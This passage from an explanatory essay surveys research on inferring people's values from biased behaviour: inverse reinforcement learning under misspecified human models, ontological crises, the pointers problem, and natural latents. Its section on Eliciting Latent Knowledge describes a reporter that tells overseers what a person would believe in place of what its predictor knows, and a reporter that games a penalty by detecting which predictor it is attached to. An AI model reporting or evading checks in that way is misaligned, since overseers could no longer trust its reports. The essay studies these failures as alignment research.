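Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of x according to her own model of the world. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 to the walker, and she believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 5% to 2%, so the impact is 100 × 0.03 = 3. If she dislikes the injection itself enough that r(o) = −1, she values being vaccinated at 2. An observer who knew the other quantities could predict this before anyone offered her the vaccine.

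The same structure gives a principled way to identify mistakes that come from false beliefs. If the walker believes that flu comes from getting cold, the vaccine has no effect on flu in her model, so she values it at −1 and refuses it. An observer who sees her buy thick socks every time flu is going round can infer that she wants to avoid flu but is wrong about how. Refusing the vaccine is then an error by her own standards. A utility function that gave "vaccinated" a score of −1 would not show this, because it records how much she values each outcome but not why. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should serve a person's actual wish or the one they would have with accurate beliefs. His example is a smoker who wouldn't smoke if he knew the risks.

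The method still depends on people being instrumentally rational, meaning that they want whatever they think will bring about the other things they want. It also can't determine r(o) from V(o) alone. A woman who assigns a value of 2 to being vaccinated might not care about flu and just like being up to date with her injections. Her reaction to news that the vaccine doesn't work against this year's strain would distinguish the two cases, provided she draws the right conclusion from it.

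The structure helps least with basic values, which don't serve any others. If the walker values the welfare of a stranger in Mumbai for its own sake, knowing that she loves her friends doesn't show how much she cares about him. The structure also can't show whether the impatient woman's preference for money now is an error. It may be one if she spends because she can't picture being old, but it may also be a basic value from which others follow. De Font-Reaulx is probably right that human values are much easier to predict than a long list of unrelated wishes would be. If so, a machine needs fewer assumptions, but it still needs some about the values on which all the others depend.

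### Language models as judges of bias

Language models come close to testing the optimistic scenario. They are trained to predict human writing, including psychology papers and novels, and a current model asked about the shopper will readily identify her anchoring bias. This suggests that machines can learn much of the common-sense theory of persons without anyone listing its principles. It doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the texts contain people's judgements about error, and whoever uses the model decides to trust those judgements.

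Research published in 2025 indicates that models learn the faults of human interpretation along with its strengths. Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked several models to predict people's choices between gambles, and the models expected people to be more rational than they are. When the models instead inferred from a choice what someone wanted, their answers agreed closely with those of human judges, who also tend to assume that other people choose rationally. One would hope for this agreement from a machine that had learned the principle of charity. But an interpreter, human or machine, that underestimates how often people err will tend to mistake their errors for preferences.

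Models also have biases that the people they learned from only partly share. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that models giving moral advice favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. Most also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well predict people better and contradict themselves less. Better scores would still not establish that a model can identify a person's real values, because its answers can only be checked against what people judge those values to be.

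A language model can supply the assumptions that behaviour lacks when people agree on them. Where people disagree, as they do about the Allais choices, it can describe the disagreement, but that doesn't determine which side a machine should act on. If it gives one confident answer, it favours one side, perhaps because of how its developers trained it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" instead. It warns that replacing human judges with language models could close off other ways for people to contest the values that such systems adopt. People would also disagree about the impatient woman. A model asked whether to lock her savings away until she retires could give the arguments on both sides, but if its answer changes with the wording of the question, whoever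 writes the question may decide what happens to her money.

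## Experiments on learning preferences from biased behaviour

A language model that labels someone's biases reproduces judgements from human writing. Researchers have also tried to supply those judgements directly. They build a model of how people go wrong, or learn one from data, and check whether it leads to the right preferences. Most of their experiments use simulated people so that the experimenter knows the true reward function. The experiments described here date from 2015 to 2022, and theorems published between 2022 and 2024 help explain when such methods work.

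### False beliefs and temptation

In 2015, most methods for inferring preferences treated mistakes as random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that could also attribute mistakes to false beliefs or temptation. In their example, a simulated person walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch and can choose a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two doughnut shops.

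The simulated people discount hyperbolically, so a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10, and lunch at the café is worth 18 but is two steps further on. Five steps before the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 10/6, or about 1.7, and the café for 18/8, or about 2.3. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for 10 and the café for only 6. A "naive" planner doesn't foresee this change of mind, so she sets off for the café by the shortest route and ends up in the doughnut shop. A "sophisticated" planner foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

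The program considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and types of planner, and calculates the probability of each given the person's route. In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café by the long route on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version without inconsistent discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and could explain the third trip only as noise.

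Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split, and the result is only weak support for the program. Their other experiments are more convincing. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and had shown a preference for the café before, and these people rated temptation as the best explanation of both the short route and the long one. Another 71 people, who were not given this background, wrote their own explanations. The program and the people agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation for each route.

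Without the background, false beliefs and simple preferences did better than temptation. Temptation explains the short route only if the café is worth more than the doughnut but not too much more, and an explanation that fits only for a narrow range of values gets less credit for fitting. This is a form of Occam's razor that doesn't need a simplicity prior. But it could only rank the explanations Evans and colleagues had allowed, and they had decided in advance that hyperbolic discounting was a bias.

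The experiments show that the program's inferences from simple behaviour roughly match people's, but they don't show that either set of inferences is correct. Evans and colleagues said that finding a standard other than human judgement was a priority for later work.

### Predicting well with the wrong values

Evans and colleagues also describe someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very accurately and still be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans developed this point in a 2017 post on inverse reinforcement learning. They argue that machine learning is good at predicting what we observe, but that accurate predictions are much weaker evidence that a model has inferred its hidden variables correctly.

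Training adjusts the hidden variables only to improve the predictions, so an observer whose model cannot represent forgetting decides that the forgetful walker dislikes umbrellas, however long he watches her. A more flexible model may not help, since it could fit the behaviour with many different combinations of preferences and errors.

### Learning the planner from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a machine could learn someone's biases without being given a list of them. It describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The natural explanation is that she underestimated the work. A machine that could explain errors only by hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft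 so that she can enjoy writing it again.

Because of the impossibility result, "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" first assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough, because a planner that minimises the negated reward function also plans in the same way everywhere. So the paper also assumes either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

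The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. One person planned optimally and five had biases: naive discounting, sophisticated discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence about where a move would lead, and underconfidence about the same. Another six planned in the same ways but chose noisily.

Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner, which took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. When some of the rewards were known, they trained the network on 7,000 policies with those rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. When none were known, they first trained the network to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the person. They scored each method by the true reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing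 the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows their average results for each group of people.

| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
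| Learned planner, starting from optimal planning | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned planner, no starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning calculation, no model of the bias | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, the two successful ways of learning the planner did 7 and 10 percentage points better than assuming noisy rationality. But the network planned only approximately, which caused other errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that these errors were much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support this for the people without noise, for whom an exact calculation that ignored their biases recovered 96% of the reward, but not for the noisy people, for whom the same calculation recovered only 48%.

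The method with no starting point did worst at recovering rewards but was often the best at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues tested the predictions by moving the walls in the grids while keeping the rewards the same. For the optimal person, this method predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from optimal planning. The rewards it inferred presumably helped the network predict where the person would go, but they did not describe what the person wanted, which is the failure that Steinhardt and Evans warned about.

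The study used small simulated worlds and only one kind of network. Better networks could reduce the loss from approximate planning. Shah and colleagues call the lack of real problems and real people a core limitation. They also acknowledge that the method relies on a very strong assumption, that people have the same biases across many tasks. For example, someone who is overconfident about writing papers may be quite realistic about cooking dinner.

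### Errors that reveal preferences

Errors can make a person's preferences easier to infer. A perfectly rational walker takes her umbrella whether that is better by 1 unit of utility or by 3. A noisily rational walker with β = 1 takes it about 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so an observer can infer how strongly she prefers taking it from how often she leaves it behind. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that in some situations rational behaviour gives no information about which of many possible reward functions someone has, while noisy behaviour identifies it exactly if the observer knows β.

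They also simulated eight kinds of bias, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 randomly generated worlds. Each world had 10 states and 64 possible reward functions, and the observer knew exactly how the person was biased. For every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses, at least one strength of the bias made the reward function easier to identify than rational behaviour did, but many other strengths made it harder.

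A driving simulation shows how a bias can make preferences easier to infer. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under all four possible reward functions, so the observer learned almost nothing from watching her. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Watching her gave the observer about one bit of information, equivalent to narrowing four equally likely possibilities to two.

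This benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as noisily rational, the result was sometimes worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person may go to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a large one further away. An observer who thinks she considered both will conclude that she doesn't value the large reward much more than the small one.

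A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid the worst inference errors. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even modelling one form of short-sightedness as another was an improvement. However, the people observed were all simulated, and an observer still needs a precise model to learn more from people's errors than from rational behaviour.

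Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to behave irrationally, for example short-sightedly, when they demonstrate a task to a robot. In 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues pursued the related idea of changing how people express their preferences to suit the machine's model. This could reduce the mismatch between people and the model, but someone must still choose the model.

### How accurate the model has to be

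Nobody will ever have a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe a reward function by a list of numbers, θ, and measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's behaviour, which is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

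The discouraging result concerns continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any model and any record of behaviour, Hong and colleagues can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong, with a squared error in θ more than half the largest possible. They change the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the record, and they reasonably consider such a case unlikely in practice.

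The encouraging result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead someone who prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. The assumption comes with a number c, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the average is over the situations the person encounters. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the error in θ.

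That limit can still be very high. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount rate:

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 40. A model with a divergence that large would be nearly useless for prediction, so the theorem guarantees very little in this case.

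The experiments are more reassuring. In three grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a larger one further away, with traps along the route and a 30% chance of each move going astray. Some simulated people underestimated this chance, and others were too short-sighted. The observer had to infer the size of the larger reward. In a second set of tests, the observer had to infer where a spacecraft's pilot was trying to land. The errors in the inferred reward stayed small whenever the error in the observer's model of behaviour was small.

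Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 real people playing the landing game. The players didn't allow enough for gravity, and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then tested models that mixed this imitation with near-optimal flying in different proportions. The observer inferred the landing site more accurately when the model included more of the imitation.

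This is good evidence that modest errors needn't be disastrous when only one number is unknown. But the game set the players' goal, so the researchers knew the right answer and could tell which actions were mistakes. Hong and colleagues also assumed that a single θ fits the data best, which leaves out the ambiguity that makes the general problem hard.

### Which wrong models standard methods tolerate

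In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in the model are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

An observer who assumes perfect optimality can't safely be wrong about behaviour in any way, by either standard. An observer who assumes noisy rationality meets the weaker standard as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. This condition holds for a walker who takes her umbrella on 73% of wet-looking mornings, even if the usual formula gets her exact probabilities wrong, but not for the forgetful walker, who takes it on 10% of them. By the stronger standard, the observer can safely be wrong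 only about β. Another common model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. An observer who uses this model can safely be wrong only about the size of the bonus, by the stronger standard.

By either standard, none of these models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what actions do. The potentials (the Φ terms) can be added to a reward function without changing behaviour because they cancel, but they cancel only at the discount rate used to calculate them. An observer with the wrong rate therefore treats some reward functions as interchangeable when they favour different policies.

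A prior over reward functions could help if it excluded the ones that the observer might confuse. Skalse and Abate consider a learner that prefers "sparse" reward functions, which are zero nearly everywhere. If the true function is probably sparse, the model of behaviour only has to be safe for sparse functions. If only a single step carries reward, a wrong discount rate does no harm, but only because the rate no longer affects which policy is best. Otherwise, restricting the possible reward functions makes little difference to which errors in the model are safe.

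These theorems treat even a tiny difference in ranking as a failure, so they don't show how much harm an error does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between reward functions. Squared distance, which Hong and colleagues used, can be misleading. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for taking an umbrella are close but lead to opposite choices, while rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but lead to the same choice. Skalse and Abate's measure first removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, then rescales each function to the same size. The distance is 0 when two functions rank all policies identically and 1 when one is the negative of the other.

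By this measure, Skalse and Abate find that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. They also object that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds. The two sets of results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues tested a few natural biases with one unknown number. Inferring a person's values in general is closer to Skalse and Abate's problem, since it would involve many unknown numbers and no guarantee that the errors are of a convenient kind.

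### When the right model of discounting isn't enough

People who discount hyperbolically create a further problem, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates with a gym membership. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits one step after that give 30. With discount weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a person prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. After buying the membership, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home.

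Only exponential discounting, where each step of delay multiplies value by the same factor, always avoids such reversals. If someone discounts in any other way, it isn't clear which policy is best, since her earlier and later selves disagree about whether she should exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that observing people who discount non-exponentially generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward functions to identify the best policy, even if the observer has the right model of how they discount.

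A variation on the gym example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first woman is a naive planner with a known level of noise. Her choices show that she values buying the membership at 1 more than going home, and that once she has it, she values going home at 1 more than exercising. A second woman might value simply being a member at 1, dislike exercise by 1 and get no benefit from it. She would make the same choices equally often. The first woman needs help to start exercising, by the standards of her original plan, while the second is better off with a membership she never uses. If both discounted exponentially at a known rate, the two choices would determine the value of every option in this example.

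So even if everyone agreed that the woman's impatience was a bias and knew its exact form, her choices might not reveal what she would want without it. Asking her or observing her in situations with different delays could help, but both require information beyond the behaviour that the theorem covers.

### Do the experiments contradict the impossibility result?

These experiments don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it applies only to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner. Evans and colleagues considered a few kinds of planner, none of which aims for low reward. In their successful tests, Chan and colleagues gave the observer at least a roughly correct account of the bias. Hong and colleagues assumed that the data single out one reward function. Shah and colleagues came closest to testing the theorem, since they ran much the same method with and without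 starting from optimal planning. It recovered 86% of the reward with that starting point and 3% without it.

These assumptions are much easier to satisfy in a simulation than with real people. Shah and colleagues could give the machine some known rewards because they had written them. For a real person, someone would have to say what she wanted in those cases, such as whether the impatient woman wanted to save. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly for this reason. To check a machine's answer about a real person, an experimenter must first decide which biases affect the person's actions and statements, and a mistake in that decision could make a wrong answer look right.

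## Whether simplicity can fix what a value refers to

The simulated people in these experiments wanted doughnuts or a safe landing, and the observer's map already showed the doughnut shops and landing sites. A machine that had learned its own model of the world might have no variables for these things. Inferring the person's values would then require matching their concepts with the machine's, and an obvious rule is to choose the simplest match that fits what both have observed.

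### A goal is short only in the right vocabulary

Suppose the walker wants the trees in her local wood to flourish. In a language with words for trees and health, this goal might take 50 bits to write down. In a language that describes only the positions of particles, a program for the goal must first define a tree, which means distinguishing an oak from a fence post and from a painting of an oak. Nobody has written such a program, but suppose it takes a million bits. "Keep as much carbon as possible within 20 metres of the ground" might take only 500 bits in the same language, because a carbon atom is easy to define by its parts. A simplicity prior in this language would overwhelmingly favour the carbon goal, even though a machine could achieve it by piling up coal, which would do nothing for the trees.

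The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of vocabulary can affect the length of a description, but here the limit is the length of a dictionary that defines one set of concepts in terms of the other. The dictionary only has to be included once, so a description of a thousand wishes about trees is little longer than a description of one. But solving the pointers problem means finding a dictionary from a person's concepts to the machine's, so we can't assume that we have it.

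Some entries would be short. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of a person who thinks of a diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. A machine might instead have a variable for each point in space that records what is there. A short program can loop over the points, find the diamond and look up which of the person's three descriptions applies. This is easy because the machine's model already contains diamonds, and it would be harder for trees and harder still for happiness.

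A sensible response is to measure the length of a goal given the machine's learned world model. A machine that predicts forests well probably has a variable for trees, because grouping particles into trees makes prediction easier. The goal "trees flourish" would then be short again. This seems the right way to apply a simplicity prior to goals, but it helps only with concepts that the machine shares with humans.

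### Putnam's argument and Lewis's answer

Philosophers have argued about a more general form of this problem. In *Models and Reality* (1980), Hilary Putnam used results from mathematical logic to argue that no theory, however complete, determines what its words refer to. If one interpretation of its words makes the theory true, many others do too.

Suppose we shuffle what words refer to by pairing everything in the world with something else, so that the walker's friend is paired with a street lamp. Each name now refers to the partner of its usual referent, and each predicate applies to the partners of the things it usually applies to. "My friend" now refers to the lamp, but the lamp counts as "happy" exactly when the friend is happy, so "my friend is happy" is true in the same circumstances as before. The same goes for every other sentence.

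A shuffle that covers every possible situation would not make a machine act wrongly, since the only way to make the lamp "happy" is to make the friend happy. Reinterpretations are dangerous when they agree with the normal one only about what has happened so far. Suppose the lamp has worked on exactly the evenings when the friend was happy. "My friend is happy" could then mean that the lamp is lit, and a machine that accepted this would have a broken lamp repaired instead of trying to make the friend happy.

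We might reply that "my friend" refers to the friend because she causes the walker to use those words. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that the word "causes" can be reinterpreted as easily as the theory's other words.

Lewis proposed a solution in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them really resemble one another. Having a certain mass is a natural property, but being either a lamp or someone born on a Tuesday isn't. On his view, the correct interpretation of people is the one that best balances fitting what they say and do against assigning natural properties to their words. He applied this to desires too. Someone's behaviour might equally fit a desire for a long life and a desire for a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants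 to live for an even number of weeks. Lewis thought we should attribute the first desire because its content is more natural. Putnam's reply about adding another sentence doesn't apply, because on Lewis's view naturalness helps make an interpretation correct whether or not anybody believes it does.

Lewis also suggested that a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, which he expected fundamental physics to identify. His answer therefore resembles a simplicity prior whose vocabulary comes from physics. This makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but trees take a million bits to describe in that language. The philosopher Robert Williams argued in 2007 that the rule can select the wrong interpretation. The correct definitions of words for large-scale things are so long that a contrived interpretation, on which the words refer to numbers,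 may have shorter definitions.

People also don't always value natural things. Influenza viruses are a fairly natural group, since they share an ancestry and a structure. But when the walker dreads "flu", she may be dreading a week in bed with a fever, whichever virus causes it. If naturalness counts for a lot, her word refers to influenza, and the machine will ignore other viruses that would make her just as ill. The word can refer to the mixed group she cares about if fit counts for more. Lewis requires a balance between the two but gives no exact way to strike it.

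### Carrying a utility function into a new model

An agent faces the same problem with its own goals when it replaces its world model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. De Blanc's example is an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms.

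His method compares the structure of the two models instead of the length of a definition. Each model is a finite list of hidden states, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and what the agent's sensors show. The actions and sensor readings are the same in both. De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each state of the new model, a probability for each state of the old one. The new utility of a state s is then

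U_new(s) = Σ φ(old state | s) × U_old(old state), where the sum runs over the old states.

To choose φ, de Blanc introduces a second map, from old states to new ones, and requires each model to approximate the other's predictions. If we translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back, we should get close to what the new model predicts directly. He measures each mismatch by KL divergence and picks the two maps that minimise the total over both directions, all actions and all sensor readings.

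He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of 10 runs, φ matched each end of the old corridor, and the square next to it, with its counterpart in the new one, and split the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle ones. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would surely expect.

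The same map gives a less obvious answer for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, its translated utility would be 1 on the fourth of the five squares and about 0.5 on the middle one. Whether this is right depends on why it wanted the third square, which the structure of the two models doesn't include. The fourth of the five squares is right if the agent wanted to be next to the right end, but the middle one is right if it wanted to be two steps from the left end. De Blanc notes that one could also argue, less plausibly, that an agent with the original goal should stop a step short of the end in the longer corridor.

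The method doesn't depend on how the states are written down, so it avoids the problem with the carbon goal. But it always returns some map, even when a person wants ghosts to be happy and their new model has no ghosts. A large remaining mismatch could be a warning, though de Blanc doesn't propose a threshold. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, his search found several different solutions that no small change would improve.

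### A fixed model that defines the values

In her review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy starts from the fact that people are always learning. The walker has many hypotheses about the world, and her values have to make sense under all of them. Kosoy therefore gives the walker a fixed "ontological model", a coarse list of states with loose rules about how actions can change them. The reward function r applies to these coarse states. Each hypothesis has its own detailed states and an interpretation map ι that assigns each of them to a coarse state, so the reward of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)).

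The map must also follow the ontological model's rules of change, so a hypothesis can't include a change that those rules forbid. To allow many different hypotheses, the ontological model gives a set of permitted probabilities for an action's outcomes, whereas an ordinary model gives exact probabilities.

Suppose the coarse states are "ill with flu", with a reward of −100, and "well", with a reward of 0. One hypothesis is that cold air causes flu, and another is that a dozen viruses do. Each hypothesis maps its own states to "ill with flu" and "well", so the walker can learn that she was wrong about the cause and still have the same reason to avoid the illness. This is an advantage over starting with one model and having to repair the utility function later.

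The scheme still needs some way to choose the interpretation map. One version of the virus hypothesis might count an infection with any of the dozen viruses as "ill with flu", while another counts only influenza. If the ontological model is loose enough to permit both, they can make the same predictions about everything the walker will ever observe, so evidence can't change their relative odds. If the influenza version is 10 bits shorter, a simplicity prior makes it 1,024 times more probable. The prior then settles what "flu" refers to without any information about which illnesses she minds. Kosoy acknowledges that hypotheses that no observation can distinguish are an open problem for her scheme.

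Demski's ghost example is a problem here too. If the only coarse states were "ancestors pleased" and "ancestors displeased", a hypothesis without ghosts would still have to assign each of its states to one of them. The model would need a third state for there being no ancestors to please, and the believer in the example doesn't know the reward for that state.

### Translating what a machine knows or predicting what a person believes

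A machine could also learn the match by training on questions that people can already answer. In a report written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked what a machine trained this way would learn.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes the video so far and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People then choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. But a robber might tamper with the camera so that the video looks fine even though the diamond is gone. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, since otherwise it couldn't predict the video. So the designers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on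 situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" works out the values of the person's variables from the predictor's variables. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and reports that belief. Their answers differ only when people can't tell what happened, as when the tampering is undetectable. As with the bridge labels, any mistakes in the training examples favour the human simulator. A machine that used the human simulator would accept the coached smile, because the simulator would report what the walker believes about her friend.

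Christiano and colleagues show that penalising complexity can favour the human simulator over the translator, even though simulating a person sounds complicated. Suppose it takes 10 million bits to describe a person's world model and how the person reasons with it. That number stays the same however sophisticated the predictor becomes. The translator is a dictionary for the predictor's variables, so it grows with the predictor. It might take a million bits for a small predictor, which would make it the simpler reporter, but 100 million for a very large one. The penalty would then favour the human simulator by 90 million bits. The translator can save some bits by reusing parts of the predictor, but so can the simulator if the predictor already contains a good model of people.

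Other penalties have similar problems. A translator relies on details of one predictor and would output nonsense if connected to another, whereas a human simulator needs only the video, so it works with many. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. However, a bad reporter could evade this penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and outputting nonsense whenever it is connected to a different one. This adds very little complexity to the reporter if the predictor is simple to describe, and a huge predictor can be simple to describe if it consists of a few physical laws applied to a vast number of atoms.

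They were more hopeful about checking for consistency. If two situations are nearly identical except that tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other, a reporter that mentions tampering only in the first looks suspicious. They suspected that some bad reporter could pass any such test, but thought their argument for this was far from conclusive.

These are worst-case arguments, since Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails. They show that penalising complexity can't be relied on to select the translator, and that the risk of getting the human simulator grows as the machine's model becomes larger than the person's. They don't show that this would usually happen. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC again worries that a search for any mapping between the two models will find the human simulator.

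### Natural latents

In later work, Wentworth looks for concepts that any good model would have to contain in some form. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but use different latent variables to explain them. It asks when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's. In the pointers problem, Alice would be the person and Bob the machine.

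Their answer is that her variable must meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the variable, so it accounts for everything that they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ is enough to work out the variable.

A variable that meets both is a natural latent. Bob's variable only has to meet the first condition.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two leaves from the same tree, which is equally likely to be an oak or a birch. Each leaf shows the species and has a size that carries no information about the other leaf. The species meets both conditions. Now suppose Bob's variable takes a value that leaves both species equally likely. Each leaf then has a 50% chance of being an oak leaf. If the leaves were independent given that value, both would be oak leaves 25% of the time, but because they come from the same tree, both are oak leaves 50% of the time. Bob's variable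 therefore doesn't explain what the leaves have in common. Any variable that does must determine the species, whatever else it contains.

The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use the first leaf itself as his latent variable, because the two leaves are independent given the first. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in that case, the first leaf alone must determine it. The same argument applies to the second leaf, so each leaf alone must determine Alice's variable, which is the redundancy condition.

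Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors. Let ε_med be the amount by which Bob's variable fails to make X₁ and X₂ independent, and ε_red the average uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing just one of them. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Once we know Bob's variable, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most

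ε_med + 2 × ε_red.

They illustrate this with someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

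The same calculation gives a much worse result for the walker's friend. With an 80% chance that the friend is happy, the walker starts with about 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The friend smiles 90% of the time when happy and 50% when not, so seeing whether she smiles still leaves about 0.62 bits on average. If the two observables are a smile and a laugh that is no more informative than the smile, the theorem limits the remaining uncertainty to 1.23 bits, which guarantees nothing because the walker started with less than that.

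Wentworth and Lorell suggest improving such limits by grouping many observations, as in groups of 500 die rolls. For the friend, this would mean using many smiles and remarks instead of one. But a friend who is being polite will probably be polite all evening, so her smiles will have a common cause other than happiness, and the mediation condition will fail.

Natural latents have an important advantage over a search for the best match, because they needn't exist. Someone's concept of a ghost may fail the conditions, which is better than matching it to something irrelevant. But the conditions are demanding, because Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide up the observables and on the probability of everything they might see in each part. A machine is useful to the walker partly because it predicts better than she does, but they can disagree only about things outside the two parts of the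 world on which the theorem relies.

The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, not that it is short or that anyone can find it. Even if a machine contained all the information needed to compute whether the friend is happy, training could still produce a reporter that predicts the walker's opinion instead.

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, criticises this research for relying on a few convenient examples, such as a gas, a coin or dogs in general, and rarely covering friendship or loyalty. It proposes working through a range of concepts, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. This is only a plan and has no results yet, but the criticism is fair. One commenter doubted that even chairs would pass, because what stools and airplane seats have in common is that a person can sit on them. A machine that never needed to sit might have no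 reason to group them together.

Another LessWrong post, *Half-baked idea*, from February 2025, tries to avoid relying on shared concepts. For example, an AI might see a room full of animals through a camera, and should care about the animals, not their images. It knows how the images behave, such as how fast and smoothly they move. The post suggests choosing the world model that contains the most objects that behave this way. A model of the world would contain more of them than a model of the camera's screen, because it also includes animals that the camera never shows.

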